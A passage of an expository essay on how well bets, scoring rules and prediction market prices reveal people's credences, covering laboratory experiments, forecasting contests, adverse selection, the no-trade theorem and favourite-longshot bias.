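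Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave tokens to 119 people in Heidelberg. Each token was worth a 1% chance of €5. In one task, people chose among four options that depended on a coin toss.

| Tokens if heads | Tokens if tails | Overall chance of €5 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38% |
| 52 | 28 | 40% |
| 72 | 16 | 44% |
| 84 | 0 | 42% |

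Anyone who only wanted the €5 should have chosen the third option, but only 34% did, and 58% chose one of the first two. In a second task, with ten choices between pairs of lotteries, 17% behaved as if risk neutral. Only 11 of the 110 people with usable answers behaved that way in both tasks. In earlier studies at the same laboratory that paid in money, the share who did was 19% to 31% in tasks like the first and 15% to 26% in the second, so the tokens seem to have made little difference.

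Caution about money can't explain these choices, because every option leads to either €5 or nothing. People seem to have treated the tokens as money and preferred a steady number of them. Oechssler and Sofianos mention a more promising approach, which is to pay people the average result of many draws from the lottery they choose. In one such experiment, most people behaved as if they were risk neutral. But this doesn't help with forecasting an election, because an election happens only once.

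### When people know how the payment works

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that a proper scoring rule worked worse when people understood it, although understanding should help. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to report the probability that the urn was red. The students could win $8 under Hossain and Okui's rule. Any answer other than the number they had just read counted as a false report.

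All the students heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, as in the table for Hossain and Okui's rule, and another group of 60 did not.

| What the students knew about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
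| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances, with a calculator for combining them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The exact chances, without a calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Most of the extra false reports were too close to 0.50. A student who believes that red has an 80% chance can see that reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 would lower the chance of the prize by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raise it by 15 points if it is blue. This may look like good insurance, and it lowers the overall chance of the prize by only one percentage point. Several students said afterwards that they stayed near 0.50 because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. The calculator worked out the overall chance for them, so its partial success suggests that some of the false reports came from arithmetic mistakes and others from a liking for insurance.

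Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 students to choose from a list of such pairs of chances, without asking about their beliefs. When the first chance in each pair had a 20% probability of being the one that counted, about half of the students chose a pair that was more even than the best one.

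The ordinary quadratic rule had a similar problem. For chances other than 50%, the rate of false reports was 39.2% among people who knew the payments and 25.6% among people who didn't. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that explaining the payments also increased false reports under a method like matching probabilities. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed many such tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

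These errors can hide real disagreements. In another experiment, 142 students competed at adding numbers and reported how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Among students who didn't know the details of the payment, men gave a probability 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who knew the details, the gap was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher who saw only the second set of reports would have wrongly concluded that the men and women were equally confident.

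Researchers can keep the details vague in a laboratory, where people have little reason to distrust the advice that honesty pays. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the details asked for them afterwards. But two forecasters who bet their own money will want to know exactly what they might lose. Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions, such as whether someone's credence is above 0.30, so that a wrong answer costs more. Someone with a credence of 0.80 who must stake an $8 prize on red or blue has an 80% chance of winning with one choice and a 20% chance with the other, so the right choice is obvious. But this is an ordinary bet, and the observer learns only that the person's credence is at least 0.50.

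### Correcting reports afterwards

A researcher can instead accept distorted reports and try to correct them. Offerman and colleagues did this with practice questions about known chances. Hossain and Okui object that the practice takes time and that people may behave differently in the real task. The Pittsburgh results also suggest that some distortions can't be corrected. If someone reports 50% for every known chance between 30% and 70%, a later report of 50% could stand for any credence in that range.

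*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency*, from the journal *Management Science*, uses prizes that a person regards as halfway in value between two others. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe had shown in 1996 how to find such prizes without knowing the person's credence. Suppose that Dana, the logarithmic bettor with $2,000, is indifferent between the two options in each of these pairs:

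- $1,000 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, or nothing if it rains and $2,500 if it is dry
- $2,500 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, or $1,000 if it rains and $2,500 if it is dry

In both pairs, the second option gives her $2,500 more on a dry day. She would give this up to get $1,000 instead of $0 in the rain in the first pair, and $2,500 instead of $1,000 in the second. These two increases must therefore be worth the same to her. If we assign $0 a value of 0 and $1,000 a value of 1, then $2,500 has a value of 2. The first pair gives p × 1 = (1 − p) × 2, so her credence in rain is 2/3. An observer who assumed she was risk neutral would have calculated her credence as 2,500/3,500, or 0.71.

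This method needs no practice questions and no assumption about the shape of Dana's utility function. But the observer worked out the value of $2,500 from prizes she would get in the rain and applied it to a dry day. The calculation is wrong if the value of money to her depends on whether it rains.

### Hedging between two payments

Researchers sometimes create an outside stake by accident. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both win $10 if their choices match. One player chooses left, thinks there is a 60% chance that her partner will too, and also gets paid for reporting this probability accurately. If she is risk averse, she may report less than 60% to earn more from the forecast if she loses the game.

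Researchers can prevent hedging between the game and the forecast by paying for only one of them, chosen at random. In 2010, Mariana Blanco and colleagues compared this method with the usual practice of paying for both. They found that many people hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and worth a lot, but that hedging was otherwise not a major problem. Small side payments for forecasts are therefore probably safe in most experiments.

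### Winner-takes-all contests

Many forecasting contests score every forecast with a proper rule and then give the prize to whoever has the highest total. Forecasters who want to win should maximise their chance of coming first, which can be quite different from maximising their expected score.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contest on a single event. Suppose the event has a chance of either 30% or 70%. Iris knows it is 30%, but Jack thinks the two chances are equally likely, so his credence in the event is 50%. Whoever's report is closer to the truth wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

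In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing strategy. Iris reports 0 and Jack reports 0 or 1 at random, so both claim to be certain although neither is. Iris wins 60% of the time. If she reported 0.30, she would beat a report of 0 only when the event happened and a report of 1 only when it didn't, so she would win half the time. Jack wins 40% of the time, but would win only 30% if he reported 0.50.

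Monroe and colleagues disproved the common assumption that such exaggeration would always disappear in contests with many events, because a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious. For example, suppose Iris forecasts 32 events and knows that the more likely outcome of each has a 90% chance, while everyone else reports 50% for everything. She then has a reason to report less than 90%.

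1. The others have an average squared error of 0.25.
2. If Iris reports 90% each time and a fraction f of the events are upsets, her average squared error is 0.01 + 0.8f. She wins if f is below 0.30.
3. If she reports 70% each time, her average squared error is 0.09 + 0.4f, and she wins if f is below 0.40.

Iris gives up accuracy to protect her lead when she moves halfway towards the others. This reasoning applies to any number of events, but her gain is tiny because she expects only about three upsets. She loses with ten or more upsets if she is honest (a chance of about 0.08%) and with 13 or more if she hedges (less than 0.001%). Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that gain.

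Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters will report almost truthfully when each is uncertain enough about the other's reports and thinks their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. Each extra point then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so a forecaster who wants to win will try to maximise their expected score. The limit on how far a forecaster would misreport any one event shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events. However, if one forecaster is even slightly better than the other, a very long contest makes the result nearly certain, so the guarantee no longer applies.

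Real contests usually have many entrants, and each must beat all the others to win. Monroe and colleagues expect this to tempt even skilled forecasters to exaggerate, as some contest winners have done. Organisers could avoid the problem by paying each forecaster according to their own score. They could also draw the winner at random, with each forecaster's chance rising in proportion to their score, but the best forecaster would then often lose.

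### Outside stakes and state-dependent utility

None of these payment rules can recover a credence when the prize is worth more to the person in one outcome than in the other. The surgeon who would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death thinks she has a 1/2 chance of dying, but someone observing his ordinary bets would infer 1/3. With matching probabilities, a prize he wins only if she dies is worth 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, of its full value to him. A lottery prize, which he could win whether she lives or dies, is worth 3/4 of its full value on average. So he is willing to swap the bet for a lottery with a 1/3 chance of winning. The quadratic rule also leads him to report 1/3, whether the reward is money or lottery tickets. Practice questions about dice wouldn't reveal the error, because he doesn't care how the dice land.

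Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation, and cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability of an event from someone with a stake in it unless the researcher completely knows that person's utility function. But in 1999 Karni, partly in work with Jean-Yves Jaffray, found ways to approach the true credence by offering larger and larger prizes. Tsakas points out that researchers using these methods would have to pay extremely large sums or ask people to imagine the prizes.

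## When a bet changes the belief or is made for another reason

The payment rules in the last section all assume that a person's credence exists before the offer and stays the same after it. Ramsey doubted this, warning in "Truth and Probability" that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" a person's opinion. He compared the problem to measuring an electric field by placing a charge in it, since the charge changes the field.

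### Bets that disturb what they measure

Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem. They imagine someone who is fairly confident of falling asleep tonight but might lie awake trying if they had bet on it. Suppose Hannah's credence that she will fall asleep is 0.90 if she hasn't bet on it and 0.60 if she has. She will refuse to pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if she falls asleep, and an observer will wrongly conclude that her credence is at most 0.70. A bet can also make her credence look higher than it was before she bet. If Hannah bets that she will be happy next week, the prospect of winning may cheer her up, although worry about losing may have the opposite effect.

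A careful bettor therefore compares the price of a ticket on A with her credence that A would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the chance to make it. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, the longer version of Rabinowicz and Eriksson's paper, is about the gap between this credence and her ordinary credence in A. The two are sure to be equal only if she learns nothing about A from the offer and the bet doesn't affect A. Maria's bet can't affect the rain in Lisbon, but she may still learn something about it from the offer if a meteorologist makes it.

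Hannah's gap is 0.30. An observer couldn't find it by offering her more bets, because each one would disturb her sleep in the same way. The observer would have to ask her how well she sleeps when she has no bet.

Taking a bet can also change a person's credence. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse just after betting on it than just before. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same pattern among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play, or had just paid to play, a game of pure chance. The usual explanation is that people dislike doubting a choice they can no longer undo. This doesn't affect the odds they accepted, but the chances they report afterwards are probably higher than those they believed they had when they agreed to the bet.

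Defenders of the betting view have several replies. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argue that when an offer changes someone's credence, the new credence guides their behaviour and the bet measures it correctly. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that people who use bets to measure credences want to know the credence from before the offer. Another reply is that credences are finkish dispositions to bet, meaning that they vanish when anyone tests them. A wire's disposition to conduct electricity is finkish if a circuit breaker opens as soon as a conductor touches the wire. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive but doubt that a disposition exists if testing it usually interferes with it.

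Sebastian Enqvist suggested consulting an imaginary double who lives in another world and bets on events in ours. The double's bets couldn't keep Hannah awake, but the double could still learn something about the event from being offered a bet. Like the double who wants only money, this one can't define Hannah's credences, because we would have to know them already.

These three replies defend the view that credences consist in betting dispositions. Someone who treats bets only as evidence of credence can give a simpler answer, which is that bets, like Jeffrey's thermometer, can be reliable within a limited range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that no range of propositions is safe, since an offer to bet could in principle be evidence about anything. But the range can be one of situations instead of propositions. If a computer picks the terms at random, and the bettor knows this and can't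 affect the event, the bettor learns nothing about the event from the offer. Many laboratory experiments meet these conditions, but a challenge from a rival forecaster doesn't.

### When a well-informed person wants the other side

Suppose Grace's credence that a new bridge will open on time is 0.60, so she would bet on it at even money. Then Victor, an engineer who works on the bridge, offers to bet that it will open late. Victor's information is right 70% of the time, and he always bets in line with it.

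1. If the bridge is going to open on time, there is a 0.30 chance that Victor would want to bet against it.
2. If it is going to open late, there is a 0.70 chance.
3. Grace's credence before the offer corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.30/0.70 gives about 0.64, which is a credence of 0.39.

Grace should refuse. An observer will conclude that her credence is at most 0.50, which is true now but was not true before Victor spoke. Anyone she expects to be right more than 60% of the time would lower her credence below 0.50. If she thought it just as likely that Victor knew nothing and had picked his side by tossing a coin, her credence would fall to exactly 0.50.

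The people most eager to bet against you tend to be those who know something you don't, a problem economists call adverse selection. John Hartigan illustrated it in a 1983 textbook by asking readers to imagine announcing a 95% chance of rain to a room full of meteorologists, who all rush to bet against them.

If Victor had wanted to bet on the bridge opening on time, Grace's credence would have risen to 0.78. She should therefore pay him no more than 39 cents for a $1 ticket and charge him at least 78 cents for one, although her own credence is exactly 0.60. De Finetti's method, in which the customer chooses the side, does not avoid the problem. If the customer already knows whether the bridge will open on time, he will buy Grace's ticket when it is going to win and sell her one when it is going to lose. If she quotes a price of x dollars, her expected loss is

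0.60(1 − x) + 0.40x = 0.60 − 0.20x.

This is smallest when x is 1, so she has the same reason to exaggerate as under a penalty proportional to the error. In a footnote added in 1964, de Finetti acknowledged that the people accepting bets might be better informed or even know the result. He wrote that this would bring in game theory.

Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, worked out the game theory of betting between two people who each have private evidence and know that the other does too. In one example, the two consider a bet on a Republican victory in the 2008 US presidential election. Each sees a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more likely if the Republican is going to win. One person starts with a credence of 0.75 and the other with 0.25. The first sees the number 0.5, which is not evidence either way, so her credence stays at 0.75. But she will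 pay no more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Republican wins. At that price her opponent sells only if his own number is 0.5 or lower, so his willingness to sell would lower her credence to 0.50.

In this example, people bet only if their initial odds differ by more than a factor of four. Two people who start with credences of one third and two thirds will therefore never bet with each other, whatever numbers they see.

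Morris proved that when the strength of the evidence varies smoothly enough, the credence a person would have from their own evidence alone lies between the highest price at which they would buy and the lowest at which they would sell. An observer can therefore use the two prices as bounds on that credence, although they may be far apart. The person with a credence of 0.75 would not sell at any price, so her bounds are 0.50 and 1.

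If the evidence comes in coarse pieces, a bettor may buy a ticket at one price and refuse it at a lower one, which can mislead anyone inferring her credence from her bets. Suppose Sofia starts with a credence of 5/6 and her opponent with one of 1/2. Each receives a tip that is right two times in three. Sofia's tip is unfavorable and lowers her credence to 5/7, or about 0.71. In Morris's model, she then buys a ticket that pays $1 at 70 cents, refuses it at 60 cents and buys it at 55 cents.

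Her opponent will sell at 70 cents whether his tip was good or bad, so she learns nothing from his willingness to sell at that price. He will sell at 60 cents only if his tip, like hers, was bad, and two bad tips lower her credence to 5/9, or about 0.56. The ticket is then too expensive at 60 cents but still worth buying at 55. An observer who offered her only the 60-cent ticket would see her refuse it and conclude that her credence was at most 0.60.

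Accepting a bet is better evidence of what someone believed before the offer than refusing one. If Grace accepts Victor's even-money bet after allowing for what he knows, her credence before the offer must have been above 0.50, and probably well above it. Acceptance by a risk-averse bettor also sets a lower bound on credence.

### Why anyone bets at all

Taken further, this reasoning seems to rule out betting altogether. The argument builds on a theorem about common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people had the same credences before they saw any evidence, and their present credences in an event are common knowledge, then their present credences are equal. *People with Common Priors Can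 Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the proof also relies on unstated assumptions, such as that their shared starting credences and the way each responds to evidence are common knowledge.

Milgrom and Stokey proved a similar result about trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), now known as the no-trade theorem. The theorem covers bets as well as purchases, and its main assumptions are as follows.

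- Before the new evidence arrived, the traders had already made every exchange that would benefit some of them without harming the others, so nobody still needs insurance.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not.
- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it.

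Under these conditions, private evidence can't lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading, and if everyone is strictly risk averse, there is no trade. If it were common knowledge that everyone was willing to trade and someone expected to gain, the traders could have agreed beforehand to trade only in those circumstances. That agreement would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, but under the first assumption they had already made every such exchange.

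Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with an even-money bet of $1 on an event. The evidence takes one of five forms, and both people know how likely each form is.

| Form of the evidence | Chance of this form and the event | Chance of this form and no event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Leo, who may bet on the event, can't tell form 1 from form 2, or form 3 from form 4. Mei, who may bet against it, can't tell form 2 from form 3, or form 4 from form 5. Suppose the evidence takes form 3. Leo knows only that it is form 3 or 4, so his credence in the event is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. Mei knows only that it is form 2 or 3, so her credence that the event won't happen is also two thirds. Both want to bet until they consider which forms of the evidence would lead the other to accept.

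1. If the evidence took form 1, Mei would know it, and would refuse because the event would be 80% likely.
2. So if Leo knew that it was form 1 or 2 and Mei accepted, it would have to be form 2, which makes the event only 25% likely. Leo should therefore refuse whenever he sees form 1 or 2.
3. Leo would also refuse if he saw form 5. By the same reasoning, Mei should refuse whenever she sees form 4 or 5.
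4. That leaves form 3 as the only case in which both accept, and there the event has a chance of exactly one half.

Neither expects to gain, so any dislike of risk will make both refuse. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. People may not need to work through all this reasoning themselves. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) showed that if two people start from the same credences and know what kinds of evidence the other might have, just discussing whether to accept a bet reveals enough to rule it out.

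People do bet, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail. The bettors may have started with different credences and not yet traded on the difference, or they may interpret the same evidence differently. One of them may want a hedge or enjoy gambling. They may also fail to think about what the other side knows. In a laboratory experiment reported in *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) gave pairs of people private information about an asset's value, in a setting where the theory ruled out trade. The pairs traded between 19% and 35% of the time. *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007), an earlier working paper, explained some of the trades with a model of "cursed" traders, who neglect the link between what other people know and how those people act.

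The reason for a bet affects what the odds reveal. If two people disagree because they started from different credences, and they have already told each other all their evidence, neither learns anything from the other's willingness to bet, so the odds they agree on lie between their credences. An observer can also easily infer the credences of bettors who ignore what their opponents know, because they act on the credences they held before the offer. If Grace ignored Victor's job, she would accept his even-money bet, and the observer would rightly conclude that her credence before the offer was at least 0.50.

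### Reputation, enjoyment and loyalty

A bettor who wants to look confident gains something from the bet besides the chance of winning money. Suppose Ruth, a newspaper columnist who is risk neutral, can risk $1,500 to win $500 on a forecast, and the publicity is worth $200 to her however the bet turns out. If she risks a dollars to win b dollars and gains g dollars' worth of publicity, she accepts when pb − (1 − p)a + g is above zero, which means that

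p > (a − g)/(a + b) = q − g/S,

where q is the ordinary break-even probability and S is the sum of both stakes. Her threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.75. The same formula holds if refusing a public challenge would cost her $200 worth of respect.

An observer who can put an upper limit on the value of the publicity can use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the error. At the same odds, $200 of publicity lowers the threshold by only 0.01 if the pot is $20,000. If the pot is $200, the publicity is worth more than the $150 she could lose, so she would accept even if she were certain of losing. Raising the stakes therefore reduces this error, although it increases the error from risk aversion.

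The outcome of a bet may also affect the bettor's reputation. A forecaster gets credit for winning a famous bet and some ridicule for losing one, and so has more at stake than the written terms state.

| Effect of the bet on Ruth's reputation | Credence she needs to risk $1,500 for $500 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Gains $200 for betting at all | 0.65 |
| Gains $5,000 if right, loses $5,000 if wrong | 0.54 |
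| Gains $5,000 if right, loses $1,000 if wrong | 0.31 |
| Gains $1,000 if right, loses $5,000 if wrong | 0.81 |

The fourth row might describe a contrarian whose readers remember the successes and forgive the failures, and the last row a cautious official. An observer who knew these figures could correct for them, but nobody can look up what a reputation is worth. When it matters much more than the money, as it may for a well-known person who bets $100, the odds say very little about the person's credence. (Publicity is an especially likely motive for bets on catastrophes, after which winnings may be worth little.)

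A community's expectations have a similar effect. Members of LessWrong, an online forum, regard betting as a virtue and usually argue that people should either accept a bet or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. They allow exceptions, for example when the other side may not pay. Someone who wants the members' respect may accept a slightly unfavourable bet, or may refuse it and announce a credence that makes the refusal look consistent. In the second case, neither the refusal nor the announcement is good evidence of what the person believed before.

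People who bet for fun also accept worse odds, and the formula for Ruth applies to them if g is the value of the enjoyment. Loyalty makes a bettor more willing to take one side and less willing to take the other. Suppose a football fan has a credence of 0.40 that her team will win, and she is offered an even-money bet with $10 from each side. Betting against her team would earn her $2 on average, but she would feel disloyal and would pay $5 to avoid that feeling. She would therefore bet against the team only if her credence in a win were below 0.50 − 5/20, or 0.25. If she gets $3 worth of enjoyment from backing the team, she will back it at any credence above 0.35. She therefore takes the bet at 0.40, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she thinks her team is more likely than not to win.

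### Influence over the outcome

A bettor may also be able to make the event more likely. Suppose Dev can raise the chance that a petition will reach its target by an amount e, through canvassing that he would pay k dollars to avoid. With a pot of S dollars, canvassing is worth the trouble if Se is greater than k. If p is his credence that the petition would succeed without the canvassing, he accepts when

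p > q − e + k/S.

If e is 0.10 and k is $100, an even-money bet with a $2,000 pot lowers his threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. With a $200 pot, canvassing would gain him only $20 on average, so he wouldn't canvass and his threshold would stay at 0.50. The error can't be greater than e, and small stakes can remove it.

That limit helps little when someone bets on their own actions. Suppose Sam would pay $50 to avoid entering a marathon, but he often changes his mind, and his credence that he will enter is 0.30. He will refuse to pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if he enters. But he will pay $40 for a $100 ticket, because he can enter and make $60, which more than compensates him. He will even pay $9,900 for a $10,000 ticket, and he would also sell one for $100, stay at home and keep the money. His bets therefore fit any credence from 0.01 to 0.99.

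Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person's willingness to bet on an act depends on how much they would gain, not on the odds. He and Isaac Levi concluded that people have no credences about the choices they are currently making. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the same argument would apply to everything a person might do in the future, and that we surely have credences about that.

Hiding the bettor's side is one way to remove the motive for interference. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Tabarrok suggested that the *New York Times* place a randomly chosen bet for Nate Silver and tell him which side he had only after the election. Silver couldn't help his side without knowing which it was. As with the coin toss, though, he would have no financial reason to quote accurate odds.

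A bettor who can't affect the event may still affect the ruling on it, by drafting the terms or arguing with the judge. The odds then depend on the bettor's credence that the judge will rule in their favour. If they think there is a 5% chance that the ruling won't match what happened, this credence can differ from their credence in the event by at most 5 percentage points. Clear terms and an independent judge reduce the error by making a mismatch less likely, but a large pot gives both sides more reason to argue over the wording.

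Observers can also misread a bet made with inside knowledge. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model pass a difficult test and accepts an even-money bet that some model will pass it this year. Her credence may be 0.99, but she has good reason to hide it, because nobody who knew would bet against her. An observer can infer that her credence is at least 0.50, but using 0.50 as an estimate would be off by 0.49. The observer would also learn little about how fast she expects AI to improve in general, since she could expect slow progress and still know that this model had passed.

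## What market odds say about the traders' beliefs

The employee could also bet under a pseudonym on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A ticket's price results from many people's trades and may not match the probability any of them assigns to the event, though news reports often treat a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

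### How a price forms

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes how trading works on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. One person posts an offer and another accepts it. On 7 May 2025, someone accepting an offer could buy a "Yes" ticket for 32 cents, worth $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April, or a "No" ticket for 72 cents, worth $1 if they hadn't. Kalshi displayed the chance of such a rise as 28%, because the last "Yes" ticket had sold for 28 cents.

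Kalshi also charged people who accepted offers a fee of about 1.5 cents a ticket at these prices. A risk-neutral person would therefore accept the Yes offer only if their credence was above about 0.335, and the No offer only if it was below about 0.266. Someone whose credence was exactly the displayed 0.28 had no reason to accept either, although they could post their own offer.

Most theories ignore the gap and the fees, and assume a single price at which people want equal numbers of Yes and No tickets. Everyone who thinks Yes is too cheap at that price buys it, and everyone who thinks it is too expensive buys No, so the price separates the two groups.

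### Manski's bounds

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2005) worked out what can be inferred from this boundary when traders are risk neutral, have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and are each too small to move the price. Suppose each of N traders has y dollars, a Yes ticket costs π dollars and a No ticket 1 − π, and a fraction F of the traders have credences above π.

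1. A risk-neutral trader spends the whole budget on whichever ticket seems underpriced.
2. The traders who favour Yes buy FNy/π tickets, and the others buy (1 − F)Ny/(1 − π) No tickets.
3. The exchange issues Yes and No tickets in pairs, so these two numbers must be equal.
4. This gives F/π = (1 − F)/(1 − π), and therefore F = π.

A price of 40 cents thus means that 40% of the traders have credences above 0.40. It doesn't show how far above 0.40 their credences are, or how far below it the other traders' credences are. If the 40% are barely above 0.40 and everyone else is certain that the event won't happen, the average credence is about 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.16. If the 40% are certain that it will happen and everyone else is just below 0.40, the average is about 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 0.64.

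In general, the traders' average credence can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents, the range runs from 25% to 75%. The range narrows as the price approaches $0 or $1, and at 95 cents the average must be above 90%.

Traders may also learn from the price, as the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem suggests they should. Manski showed that this needn't change the price. If a trader with a credence of 0.90 sees a price of 40 cents and moves halfway towards it, to 0.65, she still spends her whole budget on Yes. So an observer can't tell from the price whether the traders still hold their original opinions or have moved most of the way towards agreement.

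### The reply from logarithmic utility

Manski circulated a first draft in 2004, and other economists soon objected that few people would bet everything they had on a slight disagreement with the price. Both Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, considered traders with logarithmic utility instead. A trader with wealth y and credence q chooses the number of tickets x that maximises

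q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)),

where a negative x means buying No tickets. The purchases of all the traders must add up to zero, so the sum of y(q − π) must be zero too. The price is therefore the average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, it is simply the average credence.

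Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Forty have a credence of 0.90 and the other sixty have a credence of 0.20, so their average credence is 0.48.

| | Risk-neutral traders | Logarithmic traders |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a Yes ticket | $0.40 | $0.48 |
| Each believer buys | 250 Yes tickets for $100 | 168 Yes tickets for $81 |
| Each doubter buys | 167 No tickets for $100 | 112 No tickets for $58 |

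If the doubters' credence rose to 0.35, the average would rise to 0.57 and so would the logarithmic traders' price, to 57 cents. The risk-neutral traders' price would stay at 40 cents. The logarithmic traders' price also depends on how much money each trader has. With the original credences, it would be 60 cents if each believer had $200, although the traders' average credence would still be 0.48.

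With other kinds of risk aversion, the price is usually close to the average but not equal to it. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread credences evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the gap was typically no more than one point. Gjerstad tried five symmetric, single-peaked distributions of belief, with levels of risk aversion taken from earlier research, and found gaps of less than a cent.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested the idea on the 2004 US presidential election. The day before the election, a ticket on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. They assumed that traders resembled the public and looked for distributions of belief that fitted both facts. The average credence was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every utility function they tried, including risk neutrality. Manski's bounds for the same price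 are 0.30 and 0.80.

The estimates are so much narrower because Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that opinion was spread smoothly, whereas the extremes of Manski's range require two sharply divided camps. I think their reply succeeds for most elections and sports, but it is weaker for questions on which people form camps, unless the traders' utility is close to logarithmic. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumed that the traders have no outside stakes. If all the traders were like Elena, who would be twice as rich in a boom, a ticket on a boom would sell for well below their average credence.

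### The favourite-longshot bias

Horses that bettors consider unlikely to win tend to win even less often than their odds imply. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, and researchers have studied it since the 1940s. Bettors overpay for tickets on unlikely events and slightly underpay for tickets on likely ones.

Bets on unlikely outcomes can be overpriced even when traders are right on average. Suppose risk-neutral traders have credences spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.90, and the true chance is 0.80. By Manski's condition, the fraction of traders whose credences are above the price π must equal π, so (0.90 − π)/0.20 = π, which gives π = 0.75. A ticket that pays $1 on the unlikely outcome therefore costs 25 cents but wins only 20% of the time, so its buyers lose a fifth of their money on average.

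Gjerstad proved that when beliefs are symmetric around their average, the price always falls between that average and 50 cents if traders are risk-neutral or have relative risk aversion between one half and one. If their relative risk aversion is above one, the error reverses and the price is further from 50 cents than the average belief. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites studies that found a reverse bias in betting on American baseball and ice hockey.

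Other explanations include a taste for long shots and the tendency to treat a 5% chance as if it were 11%. A distant payment date can also push prices towards 50 cents (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). These explanations imply different things about what traders believe. If 10-cent tickets win only 6% of the time, their buyers may have overestimated the chance, or they may have known the true chance and enjoyed the gamble.

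### Bookmakers' margins

A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet, with a margin to cover costs and profit. *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2022) gives the example of a team with an 80% chance of winning and a margin of 5%. A winning $1 bet returns 0.95/0.80, or about $1.19, on the favourite and 0.95/0.20, or $4.75, on the other team.

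The break-even probabilities are 0.842 for the favourite and 0.211 for the other team. They add up to 1.053, and bookmakers call the excess over 1 the overround. A risk-neutral gambler whose credence that the favourite will win is between 0.789 and 0.842 bets on neither team. If gamblers' credences are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.90, about 29% of them back the favourite and 44% back the other team. An observer who counted the bets might conclude that most gamblers expected an upset, even though they all think the favourite will probably win.

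Dividing 0.842 by 1.053 removes the margin and gives 0.80, which is the bookmaker's estimate, not the gamblers'. In Whelan's model, if bookmakers are risk neutral, know the true chance and compete for customers, the gamblers' beliefs affect only how many bets they place. The gamblers could all overestimate the weaker team without changing the odds, because any bookmaker who tried to exploit their mistake would lose customers to a rival.

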